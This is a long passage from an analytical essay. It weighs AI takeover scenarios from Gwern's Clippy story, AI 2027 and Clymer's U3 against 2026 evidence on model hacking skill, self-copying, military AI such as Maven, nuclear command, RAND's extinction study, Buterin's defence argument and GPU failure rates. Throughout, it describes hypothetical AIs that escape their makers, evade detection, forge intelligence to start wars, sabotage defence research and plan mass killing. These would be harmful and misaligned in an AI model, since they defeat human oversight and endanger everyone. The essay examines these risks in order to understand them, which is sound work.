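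*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists conditions that helped the models considerably. OpenAI's safeguards and one of Windows' main protections were off, and the network was small, with no real users. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Most importantly for the comparison with Clippy, the network had automatic protection on individual machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate and respond.

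*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a simulated attack by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, in which a human team got into both of the organisations it targeted. A water facility quickly noticed the team and shut it out, but a government organisation didn't act on its security alerts. Clippy's escape from MoogleBook is much more like the second case, and since Clippy can choose among millions of targets, it only has to find the careless ones.

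Staying hidden afterwards may be harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the security company Irregular's tests of separate skills. The model's average score for finding and exploiting flaws was perfect, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for evading detection was only 52%, one point higher than the older model's. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets. Clippy has to be good at evasion for several days, because it loses if people cut its machines off before Clippy2 is ready.

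To hijack a billion devices, Clippy also needs a flaw that nobody else has found and that works almost everywhere. OpenAI's tests, reported by SecurityWeek, give some evidence that an AI could find new flaws. GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws on its own and, in another test, combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. Some flaws also affect a large part of the internet, such as Log4Shell, which caused a worldwide emergency in December 2021. But defenders can use the same models to look for flaws first. Gwern's story leaves this out because Clippy is the only AI of its kind.

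### What more computing buys

Gwern has a rule of thumb for why Clippy gets so much better at hacking over the weekend. In game-playing programs, ten times as much computing at the moment of play adds about 200 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. By the standard Elo formula, a program that starts level with its opponent and then gets *k* times as much computing wins with probability

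$$P = \frac{1}{1 + k^{-1/2}}.$$

That gives 76% for a tenfold increase in computing power, 91% for the hundredfold increase Clippy gets from renting, and 99% for the 10,000-fold increase it gets from hijacking devices.

The rule is plausible for hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that tests with tight limits on computing understate what AI agents can do, including on cyber tasks. The rule is much less plausible for the rest of the plot. A Go program can play out the consequences of a move exactly, and a hacker can often test an attack on a copy of the software. Clippy has no such copy of a police investigation or a laboratory experiment, so extra computing would help it less with those.

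### Copying, stealing and training on scattered machines

Copying itself is one of the easier things Clippy does. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely available models, with suitable tools, had started working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. But the computer those models used already held their files. Getting the files out of a company and paying for somewhere to run them is harder, partly because banks check customers' identities. Clippy's size makes both harder still. It is more than 350 times as big as a model with 70 billion parameters, which is about as large as the Fudan ones and takes up roughly 140 gigabytes.

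Stealing enough money doesn't require an AI. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. The sum would have funded Clippy for about five days at $50 million an hour. The theft took months of preparation, including sham job interviews, while Clippy finds its first opportunity within a day of escaping. The thieves also hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, which the security executive Ori Segal told *The Jerusalem Post* was the only new element. Clippy's thefts don't depend on the victim using AI.

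Training Clippy2 on hijacked devices is the least believable of the digital steps. Gwern's arithmetic is correct but incomplete. HQU used 4,096 specialised chips for a day, each as powerful as at least eight ordinary devices, which comes to about 33,000 device-days. Half a billion devices working for a week provide 3.5 billion device-days, about 100,000 times as much.

But this treats the devices as if they were all in one building. The chips in a data centre constantly exchange results over very fast links, whereas home computers have slow connections and drop out whenever somebody turns them off. In an early demonstration in 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect showed that training over the internet is possible by training a model with 10 billion parameters on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, around a seventieth of the Taipei limit, and used at most 112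 H100s at a time, with their owners' cooperation. Memory is another problem. Gwern has Clippy shrink to 1% of its size to fit on phones, but 1% of 50 terabytes is 500 gigabytes, more than most phones of 2026 can store.

Gwern writes that training a model of Clippy2's size would normally take so long that people would shut the network down first, so he has Clippy discover a method that cuts training from decades to days. The plot depends more on this discovery than on any of the hacking. If the new method had needed a month, the shutdown on Thursday would have come before Clippy2 was trained, and humanity would have faced only a very widespread computer worm.

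### What readers made of the machine learning

Gwern gave the story many links to research papers. He hoped people would take it for made-up technical jargon, then follow the links and discover how much of it was real. Some LessWrong readers had this reaction, but one called the links a "Gish gallop", a flood of weak arguments that nobody has time to refute. Another complained that a paper on the game-playing program MuZero doesn't show a network learning to search ahead by itself, because MuZero's designers built the search in. A third disagreed, saying that MuZero's network learns to predict what the search will find and might learn to do some searching itself.

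A reader who already knew many of the papers still couldn't work out how HQU was built. Gwern describes an evolutionary search that produces many programs, but much of the story seems to follow a single learner with a long memory.

The other main target of criticism was HQU's motive. One reader objected that training strengthens whatever behaviour has earned reward in the past, which need not produce an AI that calculates how to get the most reward in future. Others pointed out that common number formats can represent infinity, so an AI with control of its score could set it to infinity and have nothing left to do. Some readers argued that HQU would identify with Clippy, and not with one of the friendly AIs in fiction, because only Clippy's plan would earn it a huge reward.

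These are serious objections to the story's account of how HQU goes wrong, but they matter less for the question of integration. A different account of misalignment, such as the hidden goals of Clymer's U3, could replace the first day without changing the rest of the plot.

The longest exchange with Gwern was about cryptocurrency. A researcher who worked on the kind of proof that Clippy exploits said nobody would build it with the type of arithmetic in the story, because a proof that normally takes a second could then take minutes or hours. Gwern replied that cryptocurrency developers make expensive and ridiculous mistakes all the time. His argument seems stronger, because Clippy could have exploited some other flaw. The same researcher, who had also written software for supercomputers, called it absurd that HQU could spread over rented machines and run even a hundred-thousandth as well as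 before. This objection is a much bigger problem for the story, since Clippy has no other way to get smarter.

### The missing factories

Another reader said the story skips what an AI does after taking over the internet, which he had always found the hardest part to believe. Making something new usually means building a factory first, and Gwern doesn't mention one. On the second Friday, a day after coming online, Clippy2 is already manufacturing computer hardware to its own design. A real advanced chip takes around three months to make, in one of a handful of plants with specialised machines and staff. Gwern describes the tiny neural networks inside the nanomachines but never says who makes the first one or how anyone tests it.

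The reader thought a quieter AI could use its stolen money to order specialised equipment and wait a month for delivery. Clippy has made that difficult by giving everyone a reason to switch things off. Gwern told another sceptic that readers kept overlooking the engineered plagues and the nuclear war, and that he might have to add a section on the tens of thousands of companies that will one day make biological materials to order. That section would partly fill the gap, but it would also make the last weeks of the story much more like Clymer's, with an AI that sends orders to laboratories and relies on their staff not to ask what the orders are for. The companies would also have to stay open during a global recession and a partial internet shutdown that Clippy helped to cause.

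## Overcoming armed resistance

Governments have roughly 20 million military personnel and more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. To keep control, an AI has to make sure nobody uses them against its data centres. In the four stories, some AIs already run the armed forces, one sets states against each other, one hijacks weapons, and several kill or disable the population those forces protect. The AIs often combine these methods. Gwern's story describes little of what the world's armies do during Clippy's last weeks.

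### Armies that AI already runs

In Christiano's stories and *AI 2027*, AI systems command the drones, buy the weapons and advise the generals before anyone tries to resist them. This takes more access than any other method, and people have to grant nearly all of it. The AI must control enough of each major power's military that the forces still under human command can't defeat it. It needs this in all of them at about the same time because a single loyal army with nuclear weapons could threaten the data centres from abroad. *AI 2027* solves this problem with the bargain between the American and Chinese AIs.

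Until the handover is complete, people have good options. They can keep units that fight without AI, buy from suppliers whose systems don't share a model, and withhold fuel and ammunition from machines that disobey. They can also test automated forces with orders that a disloyal system would have reason to refuse. The AI therefore has to obey through years of exercises, and perhaps through real wars, and then stop obeying everywhere at once, because if one brigade's drones defect early, every other army is warned. The method seems most likely to fail at this stage, although an AI that could recognize the tests would have less trouble.

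### How far armies had gone by late 2026

The best-documented case is the United States, whose main system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The country has about 1.3 million troops on active duty. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of one every four minutes.

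The military would also find it harder each year to go back, because it can't fall back on systems it has retired. In Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Stanley told Harper's conference that the department was already very good at tactical uses of AI and was now trying to connect its supplies and logistics all the way back to procurement, one of the first military jobs that AI gets in Christiano's 2021 story.

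A shortage of secure computers is slowing this down. James Mazol, another Pentagon official, told the conference that the Pentagon can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. The department has asked Congress to fund data centres that the government would own and contractors would run. An escaped AI like Clippy would have more trouble getting into those than into rented servers, but they wouldn't protect against a model that was already misaligned when the military installed it.

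On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI across the armed services. It will be the 12th American combatant command, the highest level of operational headquarters, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). It won't start work until late 2027, according to Trevithick's *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (2026).

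Official policy still relies on human judgement. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons asked for "appropriate levels" of it, which doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that even when a person approves each strike, the approval may not amount to control.

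Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel reportedly often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a targeting system that was wrong as much as 10% of the time. On the first day of the Iran war, American forces hit 1,000 targets, including an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating says the likely cause was outdated data, and that questions remain about the role of Palantir's Maven system. Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

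Nobody has suggested that either system was misaligned. But if a misaligned system added targets of its own to a list, the same hurried reviewers would be checking them. That would let it misdirect an army for a while, which is much less than commanding one. If Maven failed, American forces would choose targets more slowly, but their crews would still have their aircraft and missiles.

### Who decides on nuclear launch

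Nuclear weapons are one reason Agent-5 puts off its coup in *AI 2027*. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch them. These are declarations of policy, and it is unclear what would enforce them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still describes human launch authority as a broad political principle that governments need to turn into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says countries are already integrating AI into nuclear systems without the frameworks to manage the consequences.

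Keeping a human in charge of executing the decision is easier than keeping one in charge of the information behind it. American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators then interpret the results (Agahi, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026). The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit now plans software that would combine data from satellites, radar and other sources and find connections that analysts miss. In 2024 the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so such tools could make an accidental war less likely.

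Using AI to check missile warnings would give a misaligned AI some influence over a launch, even without authority to order one. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computer warning of American missiles, judged it false and did not pass it on. An officer who got the same warning from a satellite, a radar and an AI that had compared their data would have less reason to doubt it.

An AI planning a takeover might care more about preventing a nuclear launch than causing one, since nuclear weapons can destroy the data centres it runs on. Human launch authority is therefore a valuable deterrent, but only against an AI whose computers people can find. Even then, a president might have to bomb American cities to destroy them.

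### Setting states against each other

The AI in Clymer's story starts its war by planting false intelligence and then forging a single order. To do this, it needs access to the channels through which officials and officers get information and orders, and it seizes most of that access.

An incident that CNN reported in September 2026 makes the first step easier to believe. During the Iran war, Keating writes, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and the intelligence report was "entirely false". Military planes were in the air before anyone found the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought it had almost started a war. This happened without anyone trying to deceive the Americans, but somebody did find the mistake. An AI trying to start a war would have to prevent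 people in both countries from discovering the deception until the shooting started.

Officials who suspect a forgery can check it through a second channel or telephone the other government. How they react depends heavily on whom they blame. RAND, an American research organisation, tested this in four exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Fifty people, including current and former officials, played the president's national security team. They first learned of a huge cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and they would need to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down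 networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both.

An AI that could make its own attack look Chinese would therefore gain time and might also deprive its opponents of their most useful ally. The participants wanted much faster ways to identify who was behind an attack. They also listed steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

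This method is weak because wars don't usually leave both sides without armies. Countries at war recruit more soldiers, build more weapons and guard their communications more carefully, while neutral countries keep the forces they had. Clymer's AI gets two weeks of heavy missile use out of its war. Stanley's comments give that some support, since he said the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars would last and asked whether its supply chains could sustain the pace of the Iran campaign for months or years. But an army short of missiles can still send soldiers to a data centre.

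### Hijacking weapons

Clippy takes over other people's drones. This also relies on seized access and works only on weapons that accept instructions over a network and have a flaw the AI can find. There may soon be many more connected machines to hijack. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots could be one software update away from embodying hostile AI.

In the second half of the RAND exercises, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the cyberattack by themselves, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They rated the US government's ability to shut down connected machines as poor. They didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, and they would have needed help from the manufacturers,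 some of them foreign. The exercises are evidence of how unprepared the government was, but they don't show how easily an AI could spread, because RAND had written the agents' spread into the scenario.

Players asked for manual backups, secure communications and ways to switch off particular systems. Shutdown switches raised worries about security and civil rights in two of the exercises. The switches could be a security risk because an AI that got hold of them could disable everything its opponents had connected to them.

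An AI that hijacked weapons would probably fail to beat an army because it could not keep them working. Missiles must be replaced after one use and drones need fresh batteries, and in 2026 people do that work. Most tanks, ships and combat aircraft also have crews on board. Clippy uses hacked drones to frighten one laboratory for part of a day, which is about as much as they could be expected to achieve. To fight a long war with stolen weapons, an AI would also need to control the depots and factories that supply them, which would take nearly as much automation as the AIs that run armies with permission need.

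### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

A sufficiently deadly attack on the population would make armies irrelevant. U3 prepares one in secret laboratories, while Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* prepares one after governments have given it control of nearly everything. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND report by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines whether such an attack could kill everyone.

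Vermeer describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove this by working through nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

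Nuclear weapons did not meet the standard. An AI that launched all 12,000 or so warheads would cause a catastrophe, but the explosions couldn't reach everybody. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

For pathogens, Vermeer gives a simple calculation. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave

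$$8.2 \times 10^{9} \times (1 - 0.9999) = 820{,}000$$

people alive. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and getting down to 4,000 would take a death rate of about 99.99995%. Many of the survivors would also be in places that had cut themselves off, where the disease could not easily follow. The AI would have to find and kill them some other way, after the collapse of the society that had supplied its electricity. RAND's team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

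The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and last for centuries. A few hundred million tons, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, would be enough to make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat", though the team was unsure what AI would contribute. Anyone attempting it would also have to hide a very large chemical industry from international monitoring.

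The team concluded that an AI would need four things in order to succeed, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

An AI's control of physical systems and its ability to operate without human maintainers both depend on integration. The first requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because in the report an AI can act in the physical world through human helpers as well as robots. The second is much harder to avoid, because the infrastructure that AI runs on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

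### Takeover does not require extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory objected to RAND's standard in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), which argues that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. Instead, they incapacitate enough of the opposition and show that further resistance is hopeless. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population. Once an AI is in control, the paper argues, it can exterminate people by any means it likes and has no reason to hurry.

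A commenter defended RAND by pointing out that its team had deliberately considered only extinction, and that losing control of the world would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another.

The Observatory is right about takeover. Clymer's story ends with about 250 million people alive, 300 times as many as in Vermeer's calculation, and they have no hope of regaining control. RAND would have to count that as a failed extinction. Russia's surrender in the story, in return for vaccines and crops, also closely resembles the Dutch surrender.

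But Rotterdam makes conquest look too easy. The Dutch army had been losing to a German invasion for several days, and the Germans were threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch also had an army to surrender to and some prospect of surviving the occupation. German bombing killed more than 40,000 people in Britain over the following year. As a share of the population, that was at least six times the Dutch deaths at Rotterdam, and Britain kept fighting. People might respond more like the British to an AI that had no soldiers and that they suspected of wanting them all dead.

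The Observatory also suggests that AI could manipulate the media until people didn't resist. That would disable a population without injuring anyone, and it is close to what happens in Christiano's 2021 story. It would work only if hardly anyone with weapons had a reliable source of information.

### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin accepts most of the plot of *AI 2027* for the sake of argument but disputes the part in which the AI kills humanity. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, although the story also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

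Buterin estimates that existing kinds of defence could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. Cleaner air might reduce transmission fourfold, immediate warning of an infection threefold and better immunity 1.5-fold, for a combined reduction of 18-fold. He says this would stop even measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so an 18-fold reduction would only just be enough, and a 10-fold reduction wouldn't be. An AI could also choose something worse than measles. But Buterin's figures are for technology that was under development in 2025, and he expects much better by 2030.

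The defences don't have to save everybody. Buterin thinks a high chance that a takeover would even partly fail would deter an AI already in a powerful position, because it would have a lot to lose. This seems right for Agent-5 and Consensus-1, which can wait, but that risk would do less to deter U3, which can't.

Buterin names three conditions for all this to work:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of the leading AI.
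- The leading AI can't hack everyone else's defences at once.
- It doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

He devotes the most attention to hacking, where he knows his optimism is unusual. Today, an attacker with a superhuman tool for finding bugs would find plenty. But developers with the same tool could find the bugs before releasing the software, and he expects defenders to win in the long run. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence is much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. To counter persuasion, he wants people, especially officials, to have their own AI advisers that are loyal to them.

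### Who would run the defences

One reply is that the defences would come from the same AIs. In the discussion below Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, pointed out that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition. If some defence stood in the way of a takeover, these AIs could fail to invent it or produce a bad version. Kokotajlo similarly argued that there would be no loyal AI advisers to hand out, because in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

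Tom Davidson, a co-author of *The Industrial Explosion*, thought people might notice if an AI sabotaged work on defences. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be evidence of sabotage, and the company could train against it. Kokotajlo doubted that the evidence would convince enough people. An AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that mattered, and its defenders would call this a reasonable difference of opinion. As a comparison, he said that OpenAI doesn't spend heavily on preventing its own leaders from gaining too much power, and that most people don't find this suspicious. Davidson admitted that companies probably wouldn't go to so much trouble, but he remained more hopeful than Kokotajlo.

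They also disagreed about whether a second company with a trustworthy AI could help. Kokotajlo accepted that it could block any particular attack if it prepared in time, but he thought a six-month lag would probably be too long, and he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson replied that six months hardly matters if physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. His reply depends on the growth rates in *AI 2027*. If factories take a year or more to double, an AI that is six months ahead in ability still has to build weapons at about the same speed as its rival builds defences. But if the leader can strike with things that already exist, as Clymer's AI does, slow construction mostly hurts the defender.

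More AIs would not help if all of them were misaligned. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, expected them to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Someone suggested one AI might do better by siding with humans in return for most of the universe's resources. Others replied that humans couldn't enforce such a deal and were unlikely to make a credible offer.

Kokotajlo conceded to Buterin that real events would probably be less clean than the scenario, which he and his colleagues had to keep short, and said he could imagine "a messy war" instead of a single decisive strike. He still expected humanity to lose, because the AI would be more skilled and would also have the stronger position. The difference matters for integration because a long war requires repairs, ammunition and electricity, whereas a single strike requires only one weapon that works. An AI that expected a war would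 therefore want far more of the economy under its control before it began.

Buterin's argument and the replies agree that the same technology can arm either side. A city's sensor network can warn of an attack, but Consensus-1 could use the same network to hide one. Gwern's story has few automated weapons for Clippy to steal, but also hardly any AI to hunt for Clippy. People in that world might have been safer with more AI in their defences, as long as it didn't all come from MoogleBook.

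Buterin worried in 2025 that governments would "get lazy and all depend on Palantir" for their physical security. The Pentagon's decision to replace several systems with Palantir's Maven is a smaller step, and Maven does not control any weapons by itself. But the decision means that a single compromised system could mislead far more of the US military in 2026 than a few years earlier.

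## Keeping the computers running without people

An AI that had defeated every army would still run on computers that people power, cool and repair. If it then killed those people, its hardware might soon fail, so RAND's team made the AI's ability to operate without human maintainers one of the conditions for human extinction.

### Why killing everyone could be suicide

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, compared losing a conflict with a superintelligence to everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. A blog post by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, argues that both sides can lose such a conflict. If everybody fell over dead today, the AI would probably stop running too, because nobody would be left to maintain its computers.

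Without people, an AI's computers would lose electricity first. Data centres mostly draw their power from a grid, and people run the grid and the power plants that supply it. Cooling systems need power too, and without cooling, a hall of busy chips overheats within minutes. Even if the power stayed on, parts would keep breaking and the spares would eventually run out. AI Impacts puts the working life of GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, at about five to seven years.

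Replacing the chips is much harder than replacing a fan. A chip factory needs millions of gallons of ultrapure water a day and hundreds of special chemicals from dozens of countries, according to *silicon leash*, by the blogger dnhkng. Before 2022, Ukraine supplied about half of the neon gas pure enough for chipmaking. China does 85 to 90% of the world's rare-earth processing. These suppliers depend on mines, and the mines depend on trucks, explosives and diesel. Much of the knowledge needed to keep this supply chain running exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it from other engineers.

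AI Impacts argues that even a very clever AI couldn't be sure it could do all these jobs itself unless it had practised. Without practice, an AI with long-term goals would be risking its whole future on skills it had never tried. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and can't run a chip factory. If the AI did practise first, people would notice it making semiconductors much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force the people who already have the skills to keep working, but it would need nearly all of them, and they are scattered around the world.

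An AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts responds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize the world's resources, but acknowledges that some humans kill others and then themselves. A reader complained that the post never tries to solve the problem from the AI's perspective, and so misses obvious ways to reduce it.

Alexey Turchin (2023) argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI can kill everyone, itself included, without robots, and can rule the world without them if it enslaves people. But to rule a world with no people in it, the AI needs machinery that works without them. Turchin thinks microscopic self-copying machines would suit the AI best, because it could build them quickly and in secret.

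Many people doubt that such machines are possible, so Turchin also describes a route that needs neither them nor a superintelligence. The AI takes over one country through human puppets, builds robots there that build more robots, and then attacks everyone else. He guesses that this buildup might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and that what the AI builds would have to be about as large as the world economy. Those two figures don't fit together well, because a country with a tenth of the world's output would need more than three doublings to get there, and even the robot zones in *AI 2027* take most of a year to double once. The AI would also have to hide all this, perhaps underground, which Turchin admits could be difficult.

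### Starting again from scrap

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), alignment researcher Steven Byrnes predicts that superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI that works more like a brain than today's language models do and needs very little computing power. It might go from unimpressive to superintelligent in two years or much less. He thinks this will probably happen before anyone has deployed it, in a world not wildly different from today's. Keeping the computers running without people would then be hardest, because the AI would have no robot economy to take over.

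One reader accepted all of this for the sake of argument but still thought humanity would have some time. However quickly the AI learned, it would need a year or more of real experiments to get the information it lacked before it could do without human industry. If it wrecked civilisation before then, its robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a single chip wired to a solar panel and controls two robots. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI gains a copy of itself, and the robots can also build more robots from scrap. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks or months.

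The reader replied that the AI would run out of power. Citing two Reddit comments, the reader argued that generators need constant attention, that the grid would collapse within days, and that the AI would have at most two weeks of electricity. Byrnes had included the solar panels so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. He granted that home solar systems where he lives switch off when the grid fails, but thought a resourceful engineer could get around that with wires and car batteries. The reader, who had missed that the AI was off the grid, agreed that it could then rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

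Byrnes's scenario also depends on the hardware lasting. He estimated that solar panels would last 30 years and GPUs decades, especially if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. The scenario also requires an AI small enough to run on one chip, which follows from his views about brain-like AI. But the largest models of 2026 run on many chips with fast links between them, and an AI of that kind couldn't run a copy of itself on every gaming computer it found.

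The robots are a weaker point. Byrnes noted that students have built remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. Making an electric motor is much harder than any of these tasks. In another exchange, a reader suspected that each generation of scrap robots would be clumsier and less reliable than the last, and that building it would wear out the originals. The robot population grows only if the average robot helps to build more than one working replacement before it breaks down. If building a robot takes three months of robot labour, the population can grow when robots last six months but will die out when they last six weeks, however clever the AI is. Nobody in the exchange had figures for how long the robots would last or how much labour each would take to build.

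Finally, the AI has to make new chips before the old ones run out. Byrnes conceded that this would take a long time, but said the AI would have as much time as it needed. He also thinks the minimum supply chain is much simpler than the real one, which companies have optimised for cost. The most advanced factories print chips with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that, according to dnhkng, took ASML 17 years and more than €6 billion to develop. Electron beams can draw finer patterns with much simpler equipment, but so slowly that no company would use them for mass production. An AI in no hurry could fill square kilometres of warehouse with millions of electron-beam machines, though it would first have to build them with whatever robots it had.

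Gwern made a similar case elsewhere, in reply to a claim that an AI which killed all the humans would soon lose its power and shut off. He answered that solar panels would keep working, that hydroelectric and nuclear plants could run unattended for weeks or months, and that nobody else would be using the electricity. (Many reactors shut down automatically when the grid around them fails, so the nuclear part looks optimistic unless the AI prepares for it.) He added that the AIs could stockpile energy beforehand, or already live in a data centre with its own power station, which companies were starting to build anyway. They would need only one working site to start from, and could use the equipment people had left behind all over the planet. He didn't think this plan would be their first choice, and compared it to chemotherapy, which is worse than not getting cancer.

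His opponent conceded a little, moving from days or weeks to months, and then described the minimum an AI would need without exotic technology: a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots about as capable as people. The opponent thought this would not be very hard to set up once AI was more integrated into the economy, but quite hard before then, because useful robots were lacking. This requirement is far smaller than Turchin's and would fit on one industrial estate.

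### How long the chips would last

AI Impacts expects chips to last five to seven years, while Byrnes and Gwern expect decades. Failure records from real machines help to narrow this down. If a fraction *f* of an AI's chips fails each year and it can't replace them, then *N* chips leave

$$N(1-f)^t$$

after *t* years.

For *f*, one good source is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which the technology company Meta lists everything that interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faults in their memory another 72. That comes to 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. (The percentages printed beside these counts fit 126 faulty GPUs better than 148, which would make it 8%.)

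Meta has since had a lower failure rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later run on about 32,000 GPUs. The same two kinds of fault caused 30% of these interruptions. With eight GPUs to a server, those faults would affect about 3% of GPUs a year. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* assumes a higher rate of one failure per 50,000 hours of use, which means losing about 16% of GPUs a year.

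Here is what each rate would do to 10,000 chips, about as many as U3 rents outside its maker's data centres in Clymer's story:

| Chips failing each year | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8,600 | 7,400 | 5,400 |
| 9% | 6,200 | 3,900 | 1,500 |
| 16% | 4,200 | 1,700 | 300 |

At 9% the AI loses half its chips in a little over seven years. At 3% that takes 23 years.

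These rates probably overstate permanent losses, because a chip that interrupts a training run hasn't always failed for good. Operators of the American supercomputer Blue Waters recorded 1,525 faults in its ordinary processors but confirmed that only 140 processors had failed. Most of the others worked again after a restart. On the other hand, the formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, although chips may well wear out with age.

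Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives a longer record. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical paper that uses its data, counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 GPUs. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, put the machine's total at more than 100,000 GPU-years, so the average failure rate was roughly 4% a year. Even so, by early 2017 the laboratory had replaced about 8,500 of the 18,688 GPUs, some of them before they failed, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. It couldn't replace the rest because Nvidia no longer made the part. An AI alone on Earth would have the same problem with all of its parts.

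The evidence from Titan also supports Byrnes on cooling. Ostrouchov and colleagues found that a GPU's reliability depended strongly on how well the machine cooled it, and that GPUs in the top cage of each cabinet failed more often than those at the bottom. An AI that ran its chips slowly and kept them cold could expect a lower failure rate than Titan's.

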